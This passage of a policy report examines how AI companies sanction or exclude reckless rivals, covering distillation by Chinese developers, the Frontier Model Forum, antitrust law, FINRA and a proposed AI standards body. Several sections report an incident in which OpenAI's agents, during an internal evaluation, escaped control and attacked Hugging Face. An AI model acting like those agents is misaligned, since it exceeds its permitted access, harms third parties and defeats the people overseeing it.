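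OpenAI's behavior after the incident may account for some of that gap. It admitted what had happened a day after finding the evidence, let outsiders read the agents' reasoning, and was praised for its candor. xAI wouldn't tell a reporter whether a system card existed. A concerned researcher might reasonably condemn a company that won't answer questions, but put questions to one that will. That would be a good reason to treat the two companies differently, because condemning a company that admits a failure discourages others from admitting theirs.

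Shared guilt and the fear of shared blame explain the difference best, with some help from OpenAI's candor.

### Judging the two cases

Both companies changed practices that affect risk. xAI added filters to a model that had given advice on chemical weapons, and OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents more closely. Rivals deserve at most modest credit for xAI's filters, because European law was pushing the company in the same direction. They deserve less for OpenAI's changes. Schulman's request may have added to the pressure for a public report, but OpenAI was already under pressure from an angry victim, possible legal trouble and its own policy on critical risks. The incident's clearest effect on a competitor was that Anthropic searched its records, which it did without being condemned.

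The accusers were not always required to meet the standard they defended. When Barak and Marks criticized xAI, developers in the United States published system cards voluntarily, and OpenAI hadn't always done so on time. Amodei's offer to admit evaluators is better, because people outside Anthropic could see whether it broke its promises. Anthropic could still withdraw the offer, just as it weakened its pledge to pause. The law Amodei requested would remove that option for everybody.

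Barak and Marks suffered little beyond some awkwardness for criticizing xAI. Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in 2026, when it published embarrassing facts about its own models that even the victims hadn't known, but it didn't do so to punish OpenAI. OpenAI itself bore most of the expense, using 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Infrastructure experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken it from an existing research budget.

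Rivals judged xAI, the newcomer, more harshly than the established companies. Marks could defend being more critical of xAI than of Google or OpenAI in 2025, but the contrast with how rivals responded to OpenAI in 2026 is harder to justify. He called xAI "reckless" over undocumented tests. In 2026, OpenAI ignored a warning, lost control of its agents and took a week to learn that they had attacked another company, yet the rivals whose reactions made the news did not call it reckless.

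## Can AI companies cut a rival off from what it needs?

In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI "reckless". Ten months later, Anthropic signed an agreement to use xAI's Colossus 1 supercomputer, according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). Marks had spoken only for himself, so the agreement didn't reverse a company position. But Anthropic now relied on xAI for some of its computing power rather than ostracizing it.

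Every AI developer relies on other companies, and some of them are its competitors.

| What a developer needs | Who controls it | What competitors have done |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, mainly; Google and Amazon also design their own, and governments control exports | Anthropic has supported US limits on exports to China |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also build AI models | xAI gave Anthropic access to a supercomputer |
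| Access to stronger models | The companies that develop them | Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, partly on security grounds |
| Data | Websites, publishers and companies that sell training data | Google and other platforms told Clearview AI to stop copying photographs, with little effect |
| A place in app stores | Apple and Google | Both left Grok up in January 2026, when three senators asked them to remove it |
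| Staff | The staff themselves | Rivals compete to hire them |
| Money | Investors, including some large technology companies | Microsoft sold its stake in the face recognition company AnyVision in 2020 |
| Safety information | Other developers, partly through the Frontier Model Forum | Forum members share it privately with one another |

Cloud companies may have turned customers away without outsiders knowing, since they don't have to announce whom they refused or why.

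Google could probably do a rival the most damage, because it rents out computers, designs chips, runs an app store and builds models. Anthropic and OpenAI control much less. Their main leverage is that they can refuse competitors access to their models. Anthropic has done this, and it is the clearest case of an AI company citing safety as a reason for refusing to supply competitors.

### The accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

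On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. This technique, called distillation, involves asking a strong model a great many questions and training a weaker one to imitate the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which leading companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to competitors distilling Claude in violation of its terms of service.

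| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each with Claude, so a single account might not have looked suspicious.

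Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

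Anthropic's main safety argument was that a copied model acquires Claude's abilities but probably not its safeguards, and so could help someone develop a biological weapon or attack a computer network. If the developer then lets anyone download the model, nobody can take it back. The claim about safeguards is plausible, because training a model on Claude's answers about coding probably doesn't teach it when to refuse. But a model that a company trains from scratch doesn't come with safeguards either. In both cases safety depends on what the developer adds, and Anthropic offered no test results for the three companies' models.

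AI companies also have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their models. Anthropic said that copying lets a competitor acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. US authorities estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

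Anthropic also used the episode to defend export controls on chips. It argued that Chinese companies' rapid progress did not prove that the controls had failed, because the progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. That may be true, but Anthropic already favored the controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published its account of the accusation. Elon Musk wrote on X that Anthropic was itself guilty of taking training data on a massive scale. His charge had some basis, since Anthropic had agreed the year before to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Fortune (2026) also questioned where standard industry practice begins. Musk's charge has no bearing on whether the three companies used fake accounts, but it weakens Anthropic's claim to be enforcing a standard that it follows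 itself. The dispute didn't stop Musk's company from doing business with Anthropic, and it announced their supercomputer agreement less than three months later.

Other American developers took Anthropic's side. On February 12, OpenAI had already complained about copying in a letter to a congressional committee, and Google had published a report on it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April, about six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such attempts. It called the collaboration rare. No comparable effort had followed xAI's failure to publish a system card, although that also involved a model without proper safeguards. Commercial interest easily explains the difference, since the copying cost all three companies money.

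### Restricting a firm and protecting a product

Anthropic forbids customers to extract Claude's abilities for a competing model. Separately, it doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. It gives national security as the reason for the sales restriction, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes a broader reason, "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

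The rule against copying protects Anthropic's product. It bars even a very careful company from copying Claude, and it doesn't restrict how recklessly a company handles its own models. Closing the fake accounts may have made the world safer, if the copied models would have been dangerous, but Anthropic would have had good reason to protect its product anyway.

Anthropic's rule about Chinese customers restricts many companies besides AI developers. A Chinese-owned company can't buy Claude even to handle its invoices, while a careless American company generally can. The rule costs Anthropic more than a critical post would, because it turns away paying customers. But it is a poor way to discipline a reckless developer, since a Chinese company can't regain access by publishing a safety framework or testing its models more thoroughly.

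One way to tell whether a refusal is a sanction for dangerous conduct is to ask whether the company could end it by changing that conduct. BIO, the drug industry association, could have readmitted Turing if Turing had lowered its prices. Philadelphia Electric could satisfy its critics by replacing its managers. But Anthropic has not named any safety improvement that would let DeepSeek become a customer.

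The policy could still be justified. If Anthropic believes the Chinese government could use Claude for military purposes or surveillance through any company it controls, one company's good behavior wouldn't remove that concern. But the purpose would then be to deny a government a technology rather than to make the companies safer.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier AI has to a club. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, Mistral, Nvidia and all the Chinese developers were not members.

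At least some of the firms outside the Forum have models capable enough to qualify, since its definition of a frontier model allows for some lag and the best Chinese models are only months behind the leaders. The safety conditions are more demanding, at least on paper. An applicant must have suitable review processes and published guidelines, show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations, and promise to help fund the Forum for at least three years. xAI has published a safety framework and might be able to make a case for membership. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had not published one by July 2026, would find it harder.

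Representatives of the member companies sit on the Forum's board, so an applicant would be asking its competitors to let it in. The Forum publishes criteria for joining, but not how it would refuse an applicant or the grounds for removing a member. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all still members in June, although all four have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The chemical distributors' association removed companies that refused an inspection, but the Forum has no comparable inspections.

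Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another about security flaws, jailbreaks, people who may be trying to steal or manipulate models, and model abilities such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Sharing is voluntary even for members. Members have also used the arrangement to write guidance on handling questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and to build datasets for testing models.

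A company outside the Frontier Model Forum misses some of this information, but withholding it is a poor way to punish recklessness. Suppose Google discovers a prompt that makes several companies' models give instructions for making a nerve agent. Keeping it from xAI would leave Grok vulnerable without slowing xAI down. The Forum seems to agree. In February 2026, it announced plans to try sharing information with nonmembers, starting with other frontier AI companies.

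The Forum's members are also unsure what they may lawfully do together. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export law, and said guidance on copying would be especially valuable. If members need reassurance before exchanging warnings, they are unlikely to agree to stop dealing with a competitor.

### Why exclusion leaks

Anthropic had already barred the three Chinese companies from using Claude, but they got access through resellers. These resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts and mix requests meant for copying Claude with requests from ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

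Better detection could close some of these routes, but an excluded company can also turn to open-weight models, which it can run and adapt without the developer's further cooperation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far behind this would leave the company by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on a broad index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

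Other measurements are similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The true gap is probably larger because, as Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Still, a company that loses access to every closed model on sale falls back by a few months, and one that already has its own frontier model may lose almost nothing.

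Moonshot's progress suggests that Anthropic's restrictions have achieved little so far. Eight months after the accusation, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). When Moonshot published the weights in November, the model was 64 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 at its release. Moonshot might have done even better with free access to Claude, or it might have found new ways to copy Claude. Either way, its competitors don't seem to have cut it off from anything essential.

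Suppliers also profit from serving everyone. If a cloud company turns away a customer worth $100 million a year, and the customer signs with another provider a month later, the company has given up $100 million a year to delay the customer by a month. To consider that worthwhile, it would have to be very confident that the customer was dangerous, or have an agreement with the other suppliers to refuse the customer too.

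Forum members have behaved much as this example suggests. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added xAI's new model to its coding assistant two days after the release (Banks, 2026). Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, so even a developer that Amazon wouldn't invite to a safety workshop can download Amazon's best open model. Banks argues that xAI now makes money whichever company wins the race, because it owns things that the others rent. Companies that sell training data have the same temptation to supply any buyer. In December, Lambert (2026) was still discussing in *Podcast #21* whether American data sellers should sell to China.

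Losing staff hasn't been decisive either. Banks writes that xAI lost all its founders in March 2026 and had caught up with OpenAI by August. SpaceX, xAI's parent, bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, and Cursor's team joined the work on Grok. If Banks is right, even a determined campaign to hire away a rival's best people might not slow it much, provided it could still pay for computers and replacements.

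### Nvidia's alliance

In July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight model to analyze the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading commercial models had blocked the work. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events and was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from one launching it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that running the Z.ai model on the company's own computers also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

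Nobody had ostracized Hugging Face, since the safeguards would have blocked the same requests from anyone. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But it had the same choice as an excluded company, and within days it found another supplier, Z.ai, which had no published safety framework. Because careful developers had taken a precaution, a customer went to a developer that had made fewer commitments.

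Later that month Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build security tools from open models and software. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the trouble at Hugging Face as a reason. Nvidia's list of partners has since grown to more than 120, including Hugging Face, Mistral and xAI. Mistral and xAI ranked low in the Future of Life Institute's index and don't belong to the Forum, but in the alliance they can present themselves as defenders of security alongside Cisco, IBM and Visa.

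Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, described the alliance as having no room for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Meta isn't on the list either. But Nvidia invites other organizations to join, and the absent companies may not have wanted to endorse a campaign for open models when they sell closed ones. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the alliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia have also all belonged to the Coalition for Secure AI since 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium*, 2024). With so many companies in more than one group, it would be hard to organize a boycott that covered everything a developer needs.

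The alliance also lobbies. Nvidia urged policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it, though the alliance was one of several groups that might have influenced the decision.

Nvidia probably has more power than any other single company to slow a reckless developer, because downloaded models still need chips to run and even more chips to improve. But its business depends on having as many developers as possible, so it has little commercial reason to use that power. Nvidia makes a reasonable case that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves, but it would also sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models. *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (Kerravala,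 2026) presents the company's September deal with Hugging Face as part of the same strategy.

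## Can competitors lawfully exclude a firm, and would an official industry body do better?

When one cloud company turns away a reckless AI developer, the developer can usually go to another. Suppliers could prevent this by all refusing together, but American antitrust law treats a joint refusal very differently from a refusal by one company. An agreement among competitors not to deal with a firm is a group boycott, and courts distrust group boycotts even when the participants have a decent reason.

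### Acting alone and acting together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A company acting alone hasn't agreed with anyone, so it may generally choose its customers and give any reason or none. Anthropic, for example, didn't need anyone's permission to stop selling to Chinese-owned companies. The main exception is that another section of the act forbids companies with monopoly power, or close to it, to get or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. Nvidia would therefore have to be more careful than Anthropic about cutting off a customer.

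An agreement needn't be in writing. Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft all drop the same customer in one month. If a newspaper had just exposed the customer's conduct, each could easily have reached the decision separately, and acting alike isn't illegal. But if their executives had met the week before to discuss the customer, and losing the revenue made sense for each company only if the others dropped the customer too, a jury might conclude that they had agreed.

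Judges assess agreements in two ways. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are so likely to harm competition that courts call them illegal per se, which means that the companies can't defend them by explaining their reasons. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Agreements among competitors to limit what they produce usually fall under the per se rule, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

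A company that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses. If a boycott cost its target $200 million, the boycotters would owe $600 million, and the target could collect the whole sum from any one of them. Even a 10 percent chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $60 million. Few companies would gain that much from making a rival slightly safer. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials think of the agreement.

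### Four Supreme Court cases

In the 1930s American dress designers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to fight manufacturers who copied their designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies, and the Guild sent inspectors to the shops. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was unlawful, and said it would be unlawful even if the copying was itself illegal.

The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

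Felstead concludes that courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, although he thinks AI's catastrophic risks might persuade some judges to be more lenient. The engineers also had an unusually weak case because they had banned price bidding on every project, however simple. Competitors could more easily defend a rule about one hazard.

Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a cooperative that bought office supplies for about 100 shops, expelled one of them without a hearing. In 1985 the US Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se. For the expulsion to be illegal per se, the shop would have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

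The last case, Allied Tube, concerned a private association whose electrical safety code many states and cities adopt as law. When the association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to vote against it, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. In 1988 the Court held that the steel companies could be liable for packing the meeting, even though they hoped to influence what governments would adopt.

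The steel companies would have been much safer lobbying the governments directly. Companies may jointly ask legislators for a rule that would ruin a competitor, even if that is their purpose. The Court established this in 1961, after railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. There are exceptions, for example when a company files baseless lawsuits merely to burden a rival. But in general AI companies may ask Congress to ban a practice that they couldn't lawfully agree among themselves to punish.

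European Union law reaches similar results through different rules. The EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including decisions by trade associations. Companies can defend a restriction if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. They could therefore defend a boycott on safety grounds in principle, but one that removed a competitor altogether would be hard to justify under the last two conditions. EU law also limits what dominant companies can do alone, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide sales.

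### Criticism, expulsion and refusal to supply

Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks took little antitrust risk when they criticized xAI in 2025, because each spoke for himself. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have issued a joint statement too, since a shared opinion doesn't stop xAI from selling anything. The risk would have been greater if they had also agreed not to deal with xAI until it published a system card. A false accusation, whether individual or joint, can lead to a suit for defamation or false advertising.

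Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would resemble the stationers' case. The Forum does useful joint work and needs membership rules, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The Forum controls little that a developer needs, so an expelled member would struggle to show that it couldn't compete. The Forum would have a stronger defense if it had written the standard down beforehand and applied it to every member.

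So competitors have the most legal freedom to expel a firm from a private association when the firm doesn't need to be a member. If insurers or government buyers began to insist on Forum membership, expulsion would become a serious penalty, and courts would examine it much more closely.

A joint refusal to supply would carry the most legal risk. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed not to rent computers to a developer until it tested whether its models could help people make biological weapons, a court could well treat the agreement as a boycott like the dress designers'. The three companies might be sincerely worried about safety, but they also build competing models and together control much of the cloud computing market. The engineers' case would be an obstacle to defending the agreement on safety grounds.

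The dress designers' case is even closer to the dispute over copied AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each close fraudulent accounts on their own systems, and there is a good argument that they may warn one another about copiers' methods. An agreement that none of them would sell to Moonshot would be legally riskier, because the Guild was also punishing copyists and its boycott was still held unlawful.

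A government can remove this legal difficulty by ordering the exclusion itself. American chip companies that obey an export ban, for example, aren't conspiring with one another. Felstead makes the same point about a law that would require developers to stop work when a model reached a dangerous level of ability.

### Does AI safety need an antitrust exemption?

The debate over an antitrust exemption intensified in September 2026, and it was mostly about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. He said some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that he wanted the government to mediate the cooperation,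 or at least make it possible, through a standards body or waivers.

OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said days later that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He didn't expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines share sensitive safety information and that the Obama administration had made clear that companies could share information about cyberattacks.

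Lehane is probably right about sharing information, but a promise to hold back products is legally riskier. Felstead discusses a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until the danger was under control. If each developer decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be low, but there would be little reason to expect rivals to join in. A formal agreement with notification, verification and consequences for defectors would be more likely to work, but those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

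In a middle version, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend. But one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's work, so a court might see the auditor as a go-between for competitors.

Lehane's examples are also weak because a friendly statement from federal agencies doesn't stop customers or states from suing. Six days after his remarks, news broke of an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's successor of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation is unproven, but company lawyers worry about suits like this.

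Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes how that worry affects daily work. An engineer who finds a flaw that also affects a competitor's model may need a lawyer's approval before calling anyone there, and busy engineers may not bother. Official opinions on whether a collaboration is legal often take months. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify copying but not how to counter it.

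There is a precedent for fixing this by law. In 2014 the same two agencies said antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Some uncertainty remained, and in 2015 Congress passed a law explicitly protecting such sharing. The Just Security article isn't neutral, because its writers had developed their own exemption proposal and advised on the current bill. It also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation whatever the law says.

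The best reply to them is that companies can blame antitrust law for their failure to cooperate when they never wanted to. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over waivers suggests. The companies could easily test this by publishing a specific plan and asking the Justice Department about it. Waiting months for an answer would be too slow for an urgent security flaw but tolerable for a standing agreement about pauses.

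Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state can authorize AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. To protect private companies this way, a state generally has to clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise what the companies do. California could do this without waiting for Congress, but it would need staff who understand the technology well enough to notice an agreement that goes too far.

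### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an exemption bill in July 2026, and two members of the House joined them. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would mainly protect companies that share information and assistance about certain AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks.

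The risks covered by the bill include AI that helps someone build a biological or cyber weapon, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes its operators' control. The bill also covers theft and copying by companies tied to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It doesn't cover all irresponsible behavior. Grok's edited pictures of real women, for example, wouldn't obviously fit any category.

Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they couldn't prove this, or if their plan was likely to increase the risks overall.

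The bill doesn't clearly rule out boycotts. It states that the clause on sharing information doesn't permit them, but it puts no such limit on the clause about joint delays, which covers agreements to limit the "use" of AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could argue that this second clause allows them to agree to withhold their models from a reckless developer.

The firms might not succeed, because they would have to show that weakening a competitor was not a substantial part of their purpose. That would be difficult if the developer sold a rival chatbot. But the bill keeps the notices to the Justice Department secret, so the developer might not learn of the agreement until it lost access. Congress could settle the question by extending the ban on boycotts to both clauses, or by stating when a joint refusal is lawful and giving the target a chance to respond.

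Senators also tried to add a narrow AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would protect incumbents from new competitors. The administration made the same charge more bluntly, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

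Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, was even harsher. He accused the market leaders of using fear to write the rules for everyone else and called their plan "a cartel by another name". Cohere is a smaller competitor of those companies, so Gomez has an obvious interest, but he may still be right.

Ferguson is right that the combination is worse than either request alone. When competitors agree to produce less, prices tend to rise, and high prices attract new firms that undercut the existing ones. A rule that makes entry expensive keeps those new firms out. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of sales for a company with annual sales of $50 billion, but 25 percent for one with $200 million.

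The usual answer is to exempt small companies or those with weaker models. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Yildirim describes as requiring independent audits only for the top AI developers. An exemption like this spares a startup the costs of regulation while it is far behind, but the startup has to bear them just as it catches up with the leaders. Incumbents can therefore support the exemption without giving up much protection from competition.

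Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on who has to obey it. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if only the leaders stopped for that long and everyone else kept the same pace, the lead would disappear. A company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for that. If everyone near the frontier stopped, the leaders would stay ahead and could keep earning money from the best models on sale. Amodei's proposal covers frontier companies in democratic countries, so it would tend to preserve the order among them while letting Chinese developers catch up. He has a commercial reason to want the first effect, but none to want the second.

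Gomez's objection about who writes the rules is harder to answer, because in Allied Tube incumbents did use a safety code to keep out a competing product. Regulators need the leading developers' advice, since few others understand the newest models, but they can get it without giving those developers enough votes to decide which models are safe. Rejecting every form of coordination, however, would leave a company that wants to slow down no choice but to fall behind alone.

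### How FINRA expels brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is the kind of industry body that AI companies have begun to discuss. It is a private nonprofit that brokerage firms pay for. Federal law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally can't stay in that business. By contrast, Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, expelled no one in the United States.

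FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. Its examiners inspect them, and its enforcement staff can demand documents and testimony. If an enforcement case doesn't settle, a panel hears it. The panel usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, and it can fine, suspend or expel a firm or bar individual brokers from the business. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

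The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and inspects its work. This supervision makes the arrangement legally possible, because courts generally let securities law override antitrust law where the SEC has authority and uses it. Competitors who set up the same panel by themselves would risk antitrust suits. FINRA's rules also require its board to have more members from the public than from the industry.

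Even FINRA can't always expel a firm quickly. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it from using a fast procedure to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably can't put a firm out of business before the government has had a chance to review the case. Anyone designing a similar body for AI would have to plan for that review.

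FINRA also has a mixed record. It and its predecessor oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, the largest penalty it had imposed up to then. That was roughly 4 percent of Robinhood's $1.8 billion revenue that year.

Kahn (2026) collects other complaints about FINRA in *A FINRA for AI?*. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of going easy on problem brokers at major firms. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labeled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises in securities lawsuits, counted at least 13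 that deserved the label.

SLCG has clients who sue brokers, and its count rests on public information that FINRA may have read differently. But the complaints are consistent with one another. A body that depends on its members for money, and whose staff may want jobs with them, will find it easier to expel a small firm than a large one. BIO's treatment of Turing suggests that unofficial associations have the same problem.

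### Hassabis's plan for a similar AI body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA. The industry would provide most of the money, enough to hire leading researchers and pay for the computing power that large tests need. The federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

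The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, whether it came from Google, a Chinese company or a group that gives its models away. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily hand over their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

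A developer could end its exclusion by fixing the model and passing the tests. That makes the plan a better way to discipline a reckless company than a private blacklist, or than Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which no safety improvement can lift. The penalty also applies only to the dangerous model, so the company could keep selling its others.

A 30-day wait for test results needn't favor anyone if every developer gets equal treatment. Suppose an entrant finishes a model 90 days after the leader finishes a comparable one. If both wait 30 days, the gap at release is still 90 days. If the leader's tests take only 10 days because the examiners know its models well, and the entrant still waits 30, the gap grows to 110. Hassabis would have the body write its early tests in consultation with the frontier developers and later create its own secret ones. Incumbents would therefore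 have the most influence early on, when the body would also be deciding what counts as a pass.

Google's competitors mostly liked the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". So did Elon Musk, whose company's model had angered safety researchers a year earlier. David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI and has generally opposed regulating it, also saw merit in the plan. Kahn cites a report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC.

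Wide support from the companies a regulator would supervise can mean that the plan is reasonable or that they expect it to be lenient. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called it self-serving. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads a safety nonprofit, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. His request is sensible, because Hassabis ties compulsory testing to the tests being "effective and robust" without saying who decides whether they are.

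A larger gap in the plan is that it mainly tests models shortly before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release test would have applied. Hassabis would encourage developers to maintain strong internal security, but they already receive that encouragement. The nuclear industry's inspectors visited working reactors, and an AI body would likewise have to inspect models that developers were still training or using internally.

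Exclusion from the American market would also work better against some companies than others. Google would lose an enormous number of customers, while a Chinese developer that gives its models away would lose less, and Americans might still download a banned model from a foreign website. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never try to sell it.

### The White House accord

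The Trump administration chose something much lighter, at least to begin with. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

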